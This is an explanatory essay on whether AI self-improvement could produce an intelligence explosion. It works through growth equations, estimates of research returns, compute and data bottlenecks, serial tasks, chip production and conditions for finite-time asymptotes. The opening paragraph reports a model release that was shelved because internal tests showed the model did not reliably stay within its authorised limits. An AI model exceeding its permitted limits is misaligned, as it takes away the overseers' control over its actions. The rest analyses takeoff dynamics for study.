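A failed check can hold back a system that is otherwise ready. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Training the model faster would not have solved that problem. But a company's own researchers can still use a model it withholds from customers, so a failed check delays the next design cycle only if it also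 restricts internal use.

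## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

A designer that could check its successors perfectly might still run out of easy improvements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, finds that other fields have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping to that schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

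The growing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law doesn't necessarily mean that self-improving AI would slow down, because a better AI system would add to the research workforce, which a better chip doesn't do. Over four decades of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, Moore's law would have sped up enormously.

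### The growth equation

To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for which researchers usually use algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or machine, adjusted for how good they are.
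- λ (lambda) is how much it helps to have more researchers at once. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, their percentage rate halves every time A doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance, but researchers can try to measure these quantities.

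While people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Under full automation it grows with A. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, for example, the same computers can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. The percentage growth rate becomes

k^λ × A^(λ−β)

This rises as the software improves if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. Progress then speeds up, because each improvement adds more to the workforce's output than to the difficulty of the next improvement. If r is below 1, improvements continue but arrive more and more slowly.

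To keep A growing at the same percentage rate while it doubles, the number of researchers must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1.39, that is 65% more researchers. Automation supplies 100% more, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.79, the workforce would have to grow by 140%, so the doubling from automation isn't enough.

The Moore's law figures imply an r of about 5, even though chip research became much harder. So r can be well above 1 even when progress requires more researchers every decade. The figure doesn't carry over to AI, though, partly because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues are interested in the case where research labour grows but the stock of computers stays roughly constant, and that constraint implies a lower r.

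### How many researchers the computers could run

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the automated workforce would be at the start. They count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one after another. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues take that as a researcher's working day:

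10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. If the figure for tokens per working day is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would need about as much compute per token as today's systems. If they needed a hundred times as much, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research and none for customers.

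Better software could then enlarge this workforce quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains some of the fall. If software alone cut costs ninefold a year, the same computers could run a hundred times as many researchers after about two years, or after about eight months if the cut were 900-fold a year.

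The amount of research such a workforce would do is much less certain. Suppose a company replaced 2,000 people with 20 million equally good machines, which is 10,000 times as many. According to the growth equation, research would go 100 times as fast if λ were 0.5, about 1,600 times as fast if λ were 0.8, and about 400,000 times as fast if λ were 1.4, which is fast enough to make a year's progress in about 80 seconds.

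That can't be right, since many experiments take longer than 80 seconds. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue similarly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that an infinite number of Alec Radfords couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They might also run short of computers, a limit that Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The growth equation leaves out these limits, so it is more useful for asking whether progress would speed up than for predicting what a sudden 10,000-fold increase would do.

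### Estimates from past progress

If progress has been steady, a researcher can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues do this as one step in calculating their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year and assume that research effort did too, so r is 1.

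That number depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, ranging from about 2.5 times a year for the text-prediction stage of large models to 10 times a year for the whole process. If effort still triples each year, r would be 0.83 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The growth of effort is no better known, because companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than 1.

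*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied more careful statistical methods to several kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill later applied the same approach to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. They measured effort by the number of published papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The table gives the range that is 90% likely to contain r according to each analysis.

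| Kind of software | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | no estimate | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 1.28 to 6.90 | no estimate |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 0.25 to 3.10 | no estimate |

Most of these ranges include values above and below 1. The range for language models is entirely above 1, but only just, and it doesn't account for errors in the data or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

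The best data come from chess programs, whose ratings show how much they improved each year. For most other fields, researchers have only one average rate of progress for the whole period. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.825 for chess, which would mean that progress fades. They also found that dividing growth rates, as Cunningham and colleagues do, probably greatly overestimates r for chess. Even with their better method, they couldn't rule out that cause and effect run partly the other way, with programmers joining a project because it is going well.

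Ho and Whitfill tried another measure of research effort for language models, based on OpenAI's compute and staff. From 2022 to 2025, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because they estimated that it accounted for two thirds of research spending. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, r comes to about 0.96, compared with about 1.9 when effort was measured by counting papers. Whether language models pass the threshold therefore depends on which of these two imperfect measures is used.

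Ideas get harder to find in AI, as in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues say that software progress would not accelerate by itself if the workforce stayed the same size, citing Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* For acceleration to sustain itself, AI systems would have to add to the research labour. Eth and Davidson thought this could be enough to overcome the growing difficulty.

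### From today's pace to ten times that pace

Chan and colleagues work out what r above 1 would mean in practice. They average the central estimates for Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation has four steps:

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
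3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. The next takes 3.4 months, the next 2.6, and so on, and the ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months.

At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Software quality would have risen 512-fold, compared with about 14-fold if the pace had stayed constant. The calculation can't extend much further in time, because the equation reaches infinity after about 19 months.

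The least reliable estimate here is the λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Ord explains that economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect". Ho and Whitfill themselves describe an exponent above 1 as unrealistic. They say that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

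If they are right about the ratio, one can lower λ to 1 and β in proportion, leaving r unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly takes overall returns of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues, sets λ at 0.4, and gets a β of 0.32. The table applies Chan and colleagues' method to these and other values, with the first doubling always taking 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
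|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | over 6 years |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | never |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 116% | never |

Capping λ at 1 delays the tenfold pace by only six months if β also falls, but it eliminates the acceleration if β stays at 1.01. The result therefore depends on whether the data determine the ratio of λ to β, which nobody has shown.

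The row with *GATE*'s values shows that r above 1 isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Progress speeds up when r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between them. With a difference of only 0.08, software quality would have to double 42 times, a more than four-trillion-fold improvement, before progress was ten times as fast. Software would probably reach some limit first.

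In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last, and the ninth would take more than a year. Even so, nine doublings would make AI software 512 times as good in about six and a half years.

All these times also depend on the length of the first doubling. A doubling every 4.5 months is more than a sixfold improvement each year, twice the rate that Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months, and 17 months becomes 29. The first doubling could also be much quicker if companies suddenly added millions of automated researchers, because Chan and colleagues start from the current pace, which human researchers produced with some help from AI.

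### Why the estimates could be wrong

AI companies added computing power and researchers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. The transformer, for example, is much better than earlier designs when trained with a lot of compute, but only a little better with less. Its invention counts as software progress, yet much of its value came from growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, the same number of researchers might produce smaller gains, so estimates of r from past data are probably too high for a world in which only the AI workforce grows.

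Counting papers can bias the estimate of r in either direction. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip parts of a network. Researchers in computer vision developed them, so a count of papers about language misses that work, but adding every paper on computer vision would include many that never helped language models. The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing work grew faster or slower than the counted work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, the total effort behind language models grew more slowly than the companies' own effort, and the estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI is too low.

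Most estimates also leave out progress from later training and better tools, which have made models much more useful. They measure only how much less compute a network needs for its initial training. Including the omitted gains would raise r.

A more basic difficulty is that economists developed the equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while Chan and colleagues use it for a workforce that could grow a hundredfold in a year or two. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current level of software limits how much researchers can achieve, so beyond a certain point, adding researchers does almost nothing until the software improves. Ho and Whitfill think this handles the problem of too many researchers working at once, but they note that the alternative's parameters are even harder to estimate.

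r would not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the small programs that carry out a network's calculations on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's capacity, they can improve by at most a factor of two, however many researchers work on them. Other methods have improved by many orders of magnitude and may have further to go. As researchers reach the limits of more methods, r must eventually fall below 1.

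Chan and colleagues' example would change greatly if r fell early. If r stayed at 1.39 for four doublings and then dropped below 1, software would improve 16-fold in about a year, and progress would reach roughly three times today's pace before slowing down. People would notice that speedup, but it is far less than a year's progress every five weeks.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data and should run experiments. For example, a company could give different teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and see how many improvements each finds. Some of the most useful experiments would require a full-size training run, which few organisations can afford.

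### More workers or smarter workers

Most of these estimates describe what Ord calls a "labour explosion", a growing number of equally capable workers. The effect of workers becoming smarter matters more for the design of a superintelligence's successor.

Chan and colleagues try to cover both cases with the same equation, E = kA. When software makes models more efficient to run, the number of workers rises in proportion, so the equation follows directly. When software makes training more efficient, a company can train a smarter model with the same computers. For this case, they assume that doubling training efficiency makes the models as useful as twice as many workers, which they admit is questionable.

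Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that allow a rough check. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also cite work on how well extra computation on a weaker model can substitute for a better model, which implies that each point is worth 16% to 35% more AI labour. Together, these figures mean that doubling efficiency is equivalent to having about two to four times as many workers.

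The assumption is therefore at the cautious end of that range. If doubling efficiency were worth four times as many workers, progress could accelerate with r only slightly above 0.5, and even the estimate for chess would be high enough.

But the figures come from separate studies of different tasks and different generations of models. Those studies also used tests with known answers, where extra attempts by a weaker model often help. Extra attempts may help less in research. Like Tadepalli, Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that more workers can't replace talent, in which case comparing smarter models to a larger workforce would understate their value.

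Ho and Whitfill give another reason r could be lower. If A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have risen much more slowly over the same years, so the same research effort would have produced a smaller increase. Smarter researchers might achieve far more, but each further gain in intelligence might also take far more work. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

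The historical data can't settle this, because nearly all the researchers were human. The data show how progress changed when more people of roughly the same ability joined a field, and β measures how hard those people found the next idea. An idea that takes thousands of people a decade to find might be obvious to a much more capable designer, or it might be just as hard to find without the same experiments.

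## Compute, data and tasks that a better designer cannot hurry

The growth equation leaves out the computers that researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 200 changes a month, its computers can test 100, and one in 50 tested changes is an improvement. The laboratory then finds two improvements a month. A designer a thousand times as productive would think of 200,000 changes, but the computers could still test only 100. Even if the designer chose so well that every test succeeded, the laboratory would find 100 improvements a month, fifty times as many as before. If choosing candidates is mostly guesswork, the gain would be far smaller.

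Ideas and tests are complements in this example, because a shortage of one limits the value of the other. They would be substitutes if careful thought could replace an experiment. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu use it to combine research compute, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort, F. If compute and labour have equal weight, their formula is

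F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes F = √(K × L). The table shows how many times larger research effort would become if labour grew and compute stayed the same.

| σ | Labour grows a thousandfold | Labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 16 | about 300 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |

If the value is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how good or numerous the researchers become. But the ceiling can be high, so a value slightly below 1 would still leave room for a large speedup.

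### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives σ. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

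Their first version counts raw compute and estimates σ at 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58% more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. If those models take ten times as much compute to train, the same research computers can run only a tenth as many such experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

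The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A unit of computation became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share on those experiments too, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

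If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must first be multiplied by labour's weight in research. With equal weights, an r of 1.39 becomes 0.70, and progress would fade. If σ is below 1, progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

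Their data don't show which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption could bias the results if the true fraction changed over time, but not if it was constant at some other value. The second version is especially vulnerable to this bias, because a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

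The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it changes the conclusion from substitutes to complements.

### Learning from small experiments

A better designer might avoid the shortage of large experiments by learning more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the computers that could run one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It raises the limit on progress once, and then the number of experiments holds progress back again. An explosion would require the limit to keep rising, so each new designer would have to be better than the last at using small models to predict how large ones will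 behave.

A superintelligence might be able to rely less on large experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could plausibly learn to do it better. A designer could also look for methods that depend less on compute, or work out some improvements by reasoning alone. A theory of how networks learn, comparable to Fermi's theory of neutrons, would help most, because the designer could use it to identify unnecessary experiments. More efficient training wouldn't be enough by itself, because experiments would need less compute but full-size models would become correspondingly more powerful, leaving the gap between experimental and full-size models unchanged.

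Past progress gives a reason for doubt. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

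Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total for small models came to less than 100. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. Extending the trend to the amount of compute that developers used in 2023 gave these gains:

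- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient.
- A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7.
- Improvements that help equally at every size contributed a factor of 2.6.

Together these make a gain of roughly 3,400, close to the 3,360 Gundlach and colleagues report. With only 10¹⁶ calculations, about a millionth of the compute used in 2023, the gain could be as low as 20. Much of the progress therefore came from a few inventions becoming more valuable as companies bought more computers, though it looked like a steady stream of inventions.

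Growth in compute can look like progress even when nobody invents anything. If a company trains the same kind of transformer on more compute each year, the transformer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't change relative to an ordinary transformer. A designer with a fixed stock of chips would not see this rise.

The study also suggests that small experiments can miss good ideas, because an invention that greatly improves a large model may help a small one only slightly, or even make it worse. However, Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage by comparing models of several sizes, all with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. A designer who routinely made such comparisons might recognise these inventions with little compute, provided the trend continued at sizes it hadn't tested.

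That large assumption also applies to the historical estimate. The 352-fold gain depends on extending a line far beyond the experiments, so a small error in the line's slope would change the gain considerably. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, which may make the LSTM look worse than it is. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out newer ways of training models to reason.

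Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how dependence on scale could limit self-improvement. Suppose A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

Researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. Researchers who expected compute to stay fixed would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do, and so would a superintelligence confined to today's computers. We don't know how much such a search would find.

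### Growth spurts

AI may also become good at one part of model-building much sooner than another. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts and A is the efficiency of the whole. Suppose AI can improve only the second part, so A₁ stays at 1.

| A₂ | A | Gain in A from doubling A₂ again |
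|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.5% |

Suppose AI can improve only the second of two parts, and each part initially needs one unit of compute, for a total of two. Making the second part ten times as efficient cuts the total to 1.1 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 1.01, but the total can never fall below one. Progress would therefore accelerate and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress could resume if AI learned to improve the first part as well.

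They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. Checking a new network design takes more, since it may require training a large model. This difference could matter a great deal, because one change of network design, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, supplied 72% of the progress (measured in doublings) that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. An AI system that could make many small improvements but no large ones would probably produce a spurt of progress.

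Such spurts seem more likely on the way to superintelligence than after it, since a superintelligence would by definition be good at nearly every kind of intellectual work. A spurt could still happen afterwards if the neglected part depended on something other than thought, such as new measurements.

### Data and feedback

More capable models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations for a model to copy, but they may have little to show a model that is already better than they are.

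Practice on automatically checked problems has partly filled the gap in mathematics and programming, and it suits AI research too. Feedback is slower in other subjects. Suppose an AI designs drugs and each trial takes six months. However quickly it thinks, it can learn from at most two rounds of results a year. It could run more trials at once, but each round would still have to wait for the results of the one before.

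Slow feedback may therefore limit what a successor is good at more than whether anyone can build one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI needs only narrow capabilities to keep improving AI, so a series of machines could rapidly get better at making AI more efficient without improving as much at medicine or business. Broad capabilities could catch up if the machines discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, since they would then learn more from the same amount of slow, expensive feedback.

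Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that data account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues mention a study that found a tenfold gain in efficiency from one carefully selected dataset, but found that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

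If Millidge is right, the prospects for faster growth depend on which data a better designer could supply. Removing poor text from a collection appears to give a one-time benefit. Writing new practice tasks with reliable scoring could keep helping for much longer, and AI systems could do some of that work.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even with ample computers and data, a large workforce can't do every step of a project at once, because some steps use the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and 90 weeks of that work can be divided among others but the other ten must be done in order. A thousand equally good researchers would finish it in 10.09 weeks, and a million would still need just over ten.

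A faster researcher can get around this limit, which extra colleagues can't do. One who thinks fifty times as fast could finish the project alone in two weeks if it consists only of thinking. But if five weeks of the project are spent waiting for experiments on computers that can't run any faster, it takes almost seven weeks. A more intelligent researcher might also see how to skip some steps, which adding copies or speed wouldn't achieve.

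Trammell analysed limits of this kind in a July 2026 paper on the "bounded parallelizability" of research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that he adds to the usual models the extent to which researchers can usefully work at the same time.

Historical data are a poor guide to that quantity because they come from periods of much slower growth. A field may never run out of work to divide if its workforce doubles over a decade, but it could run out immediately if its workforce grows 10,000-fold in a year.

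### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Some research tasks may remain with people for a while, perhaps because they require physical work, personal judgement or legal authority. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

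Tasks that AI cannot speed up can limit progress more than compute or data. Consider a project with ten tasks of equal length, nine of which AI does a thousand times as fast. If the tasks must be done in sequence, the whole project goes only 9.9 times as fast, because the tenth task takes as long as before. If extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for the tenth, as when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, research output rises about 500-fold.

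Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use that more favourable assumption in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* to study the whole economy. In their model, AI does some of the work in every industry and in research, and companies reinvest the extra output in more AI. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. They calculate that AI would need to take over only 13% of tasks for this to happen, if it did so evenly across the economy. Automating a task in computer-hardware research would contribute about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware research.

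The 13% figure is surprisingly low, and Davidson and colleagues warn that it assumes there are no bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers makes each one less valuable, an effect they call "endogenous dampening", and growth tails off. They find that automation can overcome this if it spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In the ten-task project, for instance, automating half of the remaining task would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to twentyfold, and automating half of what was left would raise it to fortyfold. Tadepalli reached a similar result for AI research, in which the human share can shrink without reaching zero.

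Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth either. Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy only just past it could take many decades to reach the explosive stage. Yet in one rough calculation, which again assumes no bottlenecks, fully automating software research and automating a little elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate, so predicting which outcome will occur is mostly guesswork.

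### When AI also improves and makes the chips

Most of the compute limits above assume a fixed stock of chips. That is reasonable over a few months but not over several years, because the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. At that rate it would grow about 35-fold in three years. As Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI can contribute to this growth before it designs or builds any chips, because better models earn more money that companies can spend on computers.

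AI could also do the work of improving and producing chips. Forethought's report *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by how much of this work AI must do for each to occur. Each type in the table includes the automation in the rows above it.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
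|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Research on chips and chip-making equipment | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | Building and running chip factories, including the supply of materials | Years to build new factories | 90% | 10²³-fold |

The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work in question and that there are no human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The authors call their numbers very rough. The growth figures are estimates of how far each type could go before approaching physical limits, and the last figure assumes that all the energy is captured on Earth.

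A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but it helps little until factories have made many of the chips. The report estimates that matching the existing stock would take about twelve months, though a company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips. A new factory takes years to build. After that, robots could build more factories and more robots, so production could keep accelerating even if software research had stalled. An intelligence explosion might therefore still happen if the software feedback loop was too weak to sustain one, but it would start much more slowly.

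More chips would ease some of these limits more than others. They would allow more experiments, but the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same if companies enlarged their training runs in proportion. The larger runs would still produce better models and make inventions such as the transformer more valuable. Feedback from medicine or industry would remain slow, although robots could carry out more physical experiments at once.

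People can also obstruct the building of data centres more easily than they can obstruct a change in software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In one scenario in the Forethought report, AI-driven research quickly makes software about a thousand times as efficient, then slows down as its returns diminish. For a long time afterwards, progress continues only as quickly as industry can introduce better chips and build new factories. It speeds up again once AI has improved those processes too. In another scenario, software improves at least a millionfold before progress slows. By then, AI can design and build chip factories so much faster that better hardware keeps progress going without a noticeable pause.

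## How the length of a design cycle shapes growth

A designer that waits three months for a training run, or years for a chip factory, can't use the result until the wait is over. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out this wait, and Ord shows that including it changes the kind of growth they predict. He begins without it, using a simple equation for a system that improves itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

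A is capability, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much faster a system improves as it becomes more capable. This r is not the ratio λ/β that measured the returns to research. In the table, A starts at 1, k is 1, and time is in years.

| r | Type of growth | A after 0.5 years | A after 0.9 years | A after 0.99 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 11 |
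| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 | none, since A becomes infinite after 1 year |

When r is 2, capability takes six months to double, then three months, then six weeks, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into one year, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at the end of the year and capability passes every finite level before then.

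The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that with any exponent above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, although that time may be far off. With an exponent of 1.01, this would happen in the example after 100 years instead of one.

It would be easy to conclude that anything faster than exponential growth must reach infinity at some date. But that is true only when the speed of improvement is a power of A. Ord gives a counterexample:

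dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after about 0.69 years, 10,000 after another 0.69, and 100 million after another 0.69. The number of zeros doubles every 0.69 years, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But A is always finite, and after 14 years it has only about a million zeros. Moravec found the same pattern in a similar equation, and squaring the logarithm brought the asymptote back.

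Growth of this kind could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned from one another. Ord admits that these conditions are narrow, and that slightly harder research or more duplicated work could easily rule it out. But growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote becomes much more common when improvements arrive in steps.

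### Improvement in steps

A microphone near its own speaker howls because each sound returns louder than before. If the two are 30 metres apart, Ord notes, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which people often don't notice. AI design cycles can take months or years, so the steps in intelligence growth are too long to ignore.

With r at 2, the smooth curve in the table became infinite after a year. If the same system could use its improvements only once a year, each cycle would add A² to A, and capability would go from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. Capability would never become infinite, because only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if a cycle takes a second, or if cycles keep getting shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

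In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add such a wait to the equation that Chan and colleagues use. In their version, the size of the automated workforce depends on how good the software was three months earlier, while the difficulty of the next idea depends on how good it is now. The wait removes the asymptote, however strong the returns to research are. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is still much faster than exponential.

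The length of a cycle, or generation time, is different from the time capability takes to double. If a company released a new system every three months and the successive gains were twofold, fourfold, sixteenfold and 256-fold, the average doubling time within each cycle would fall from three months to about 11 days, but each system would still take three months to arrive. Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but we need to know the generation time to tell whether there could be a vertical asymptote.

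### The condition for an asymptote

Ord states the exact condition as a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the *n*th cycle and ΔAₙ is the capability it adds, then capability has an asymptote if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

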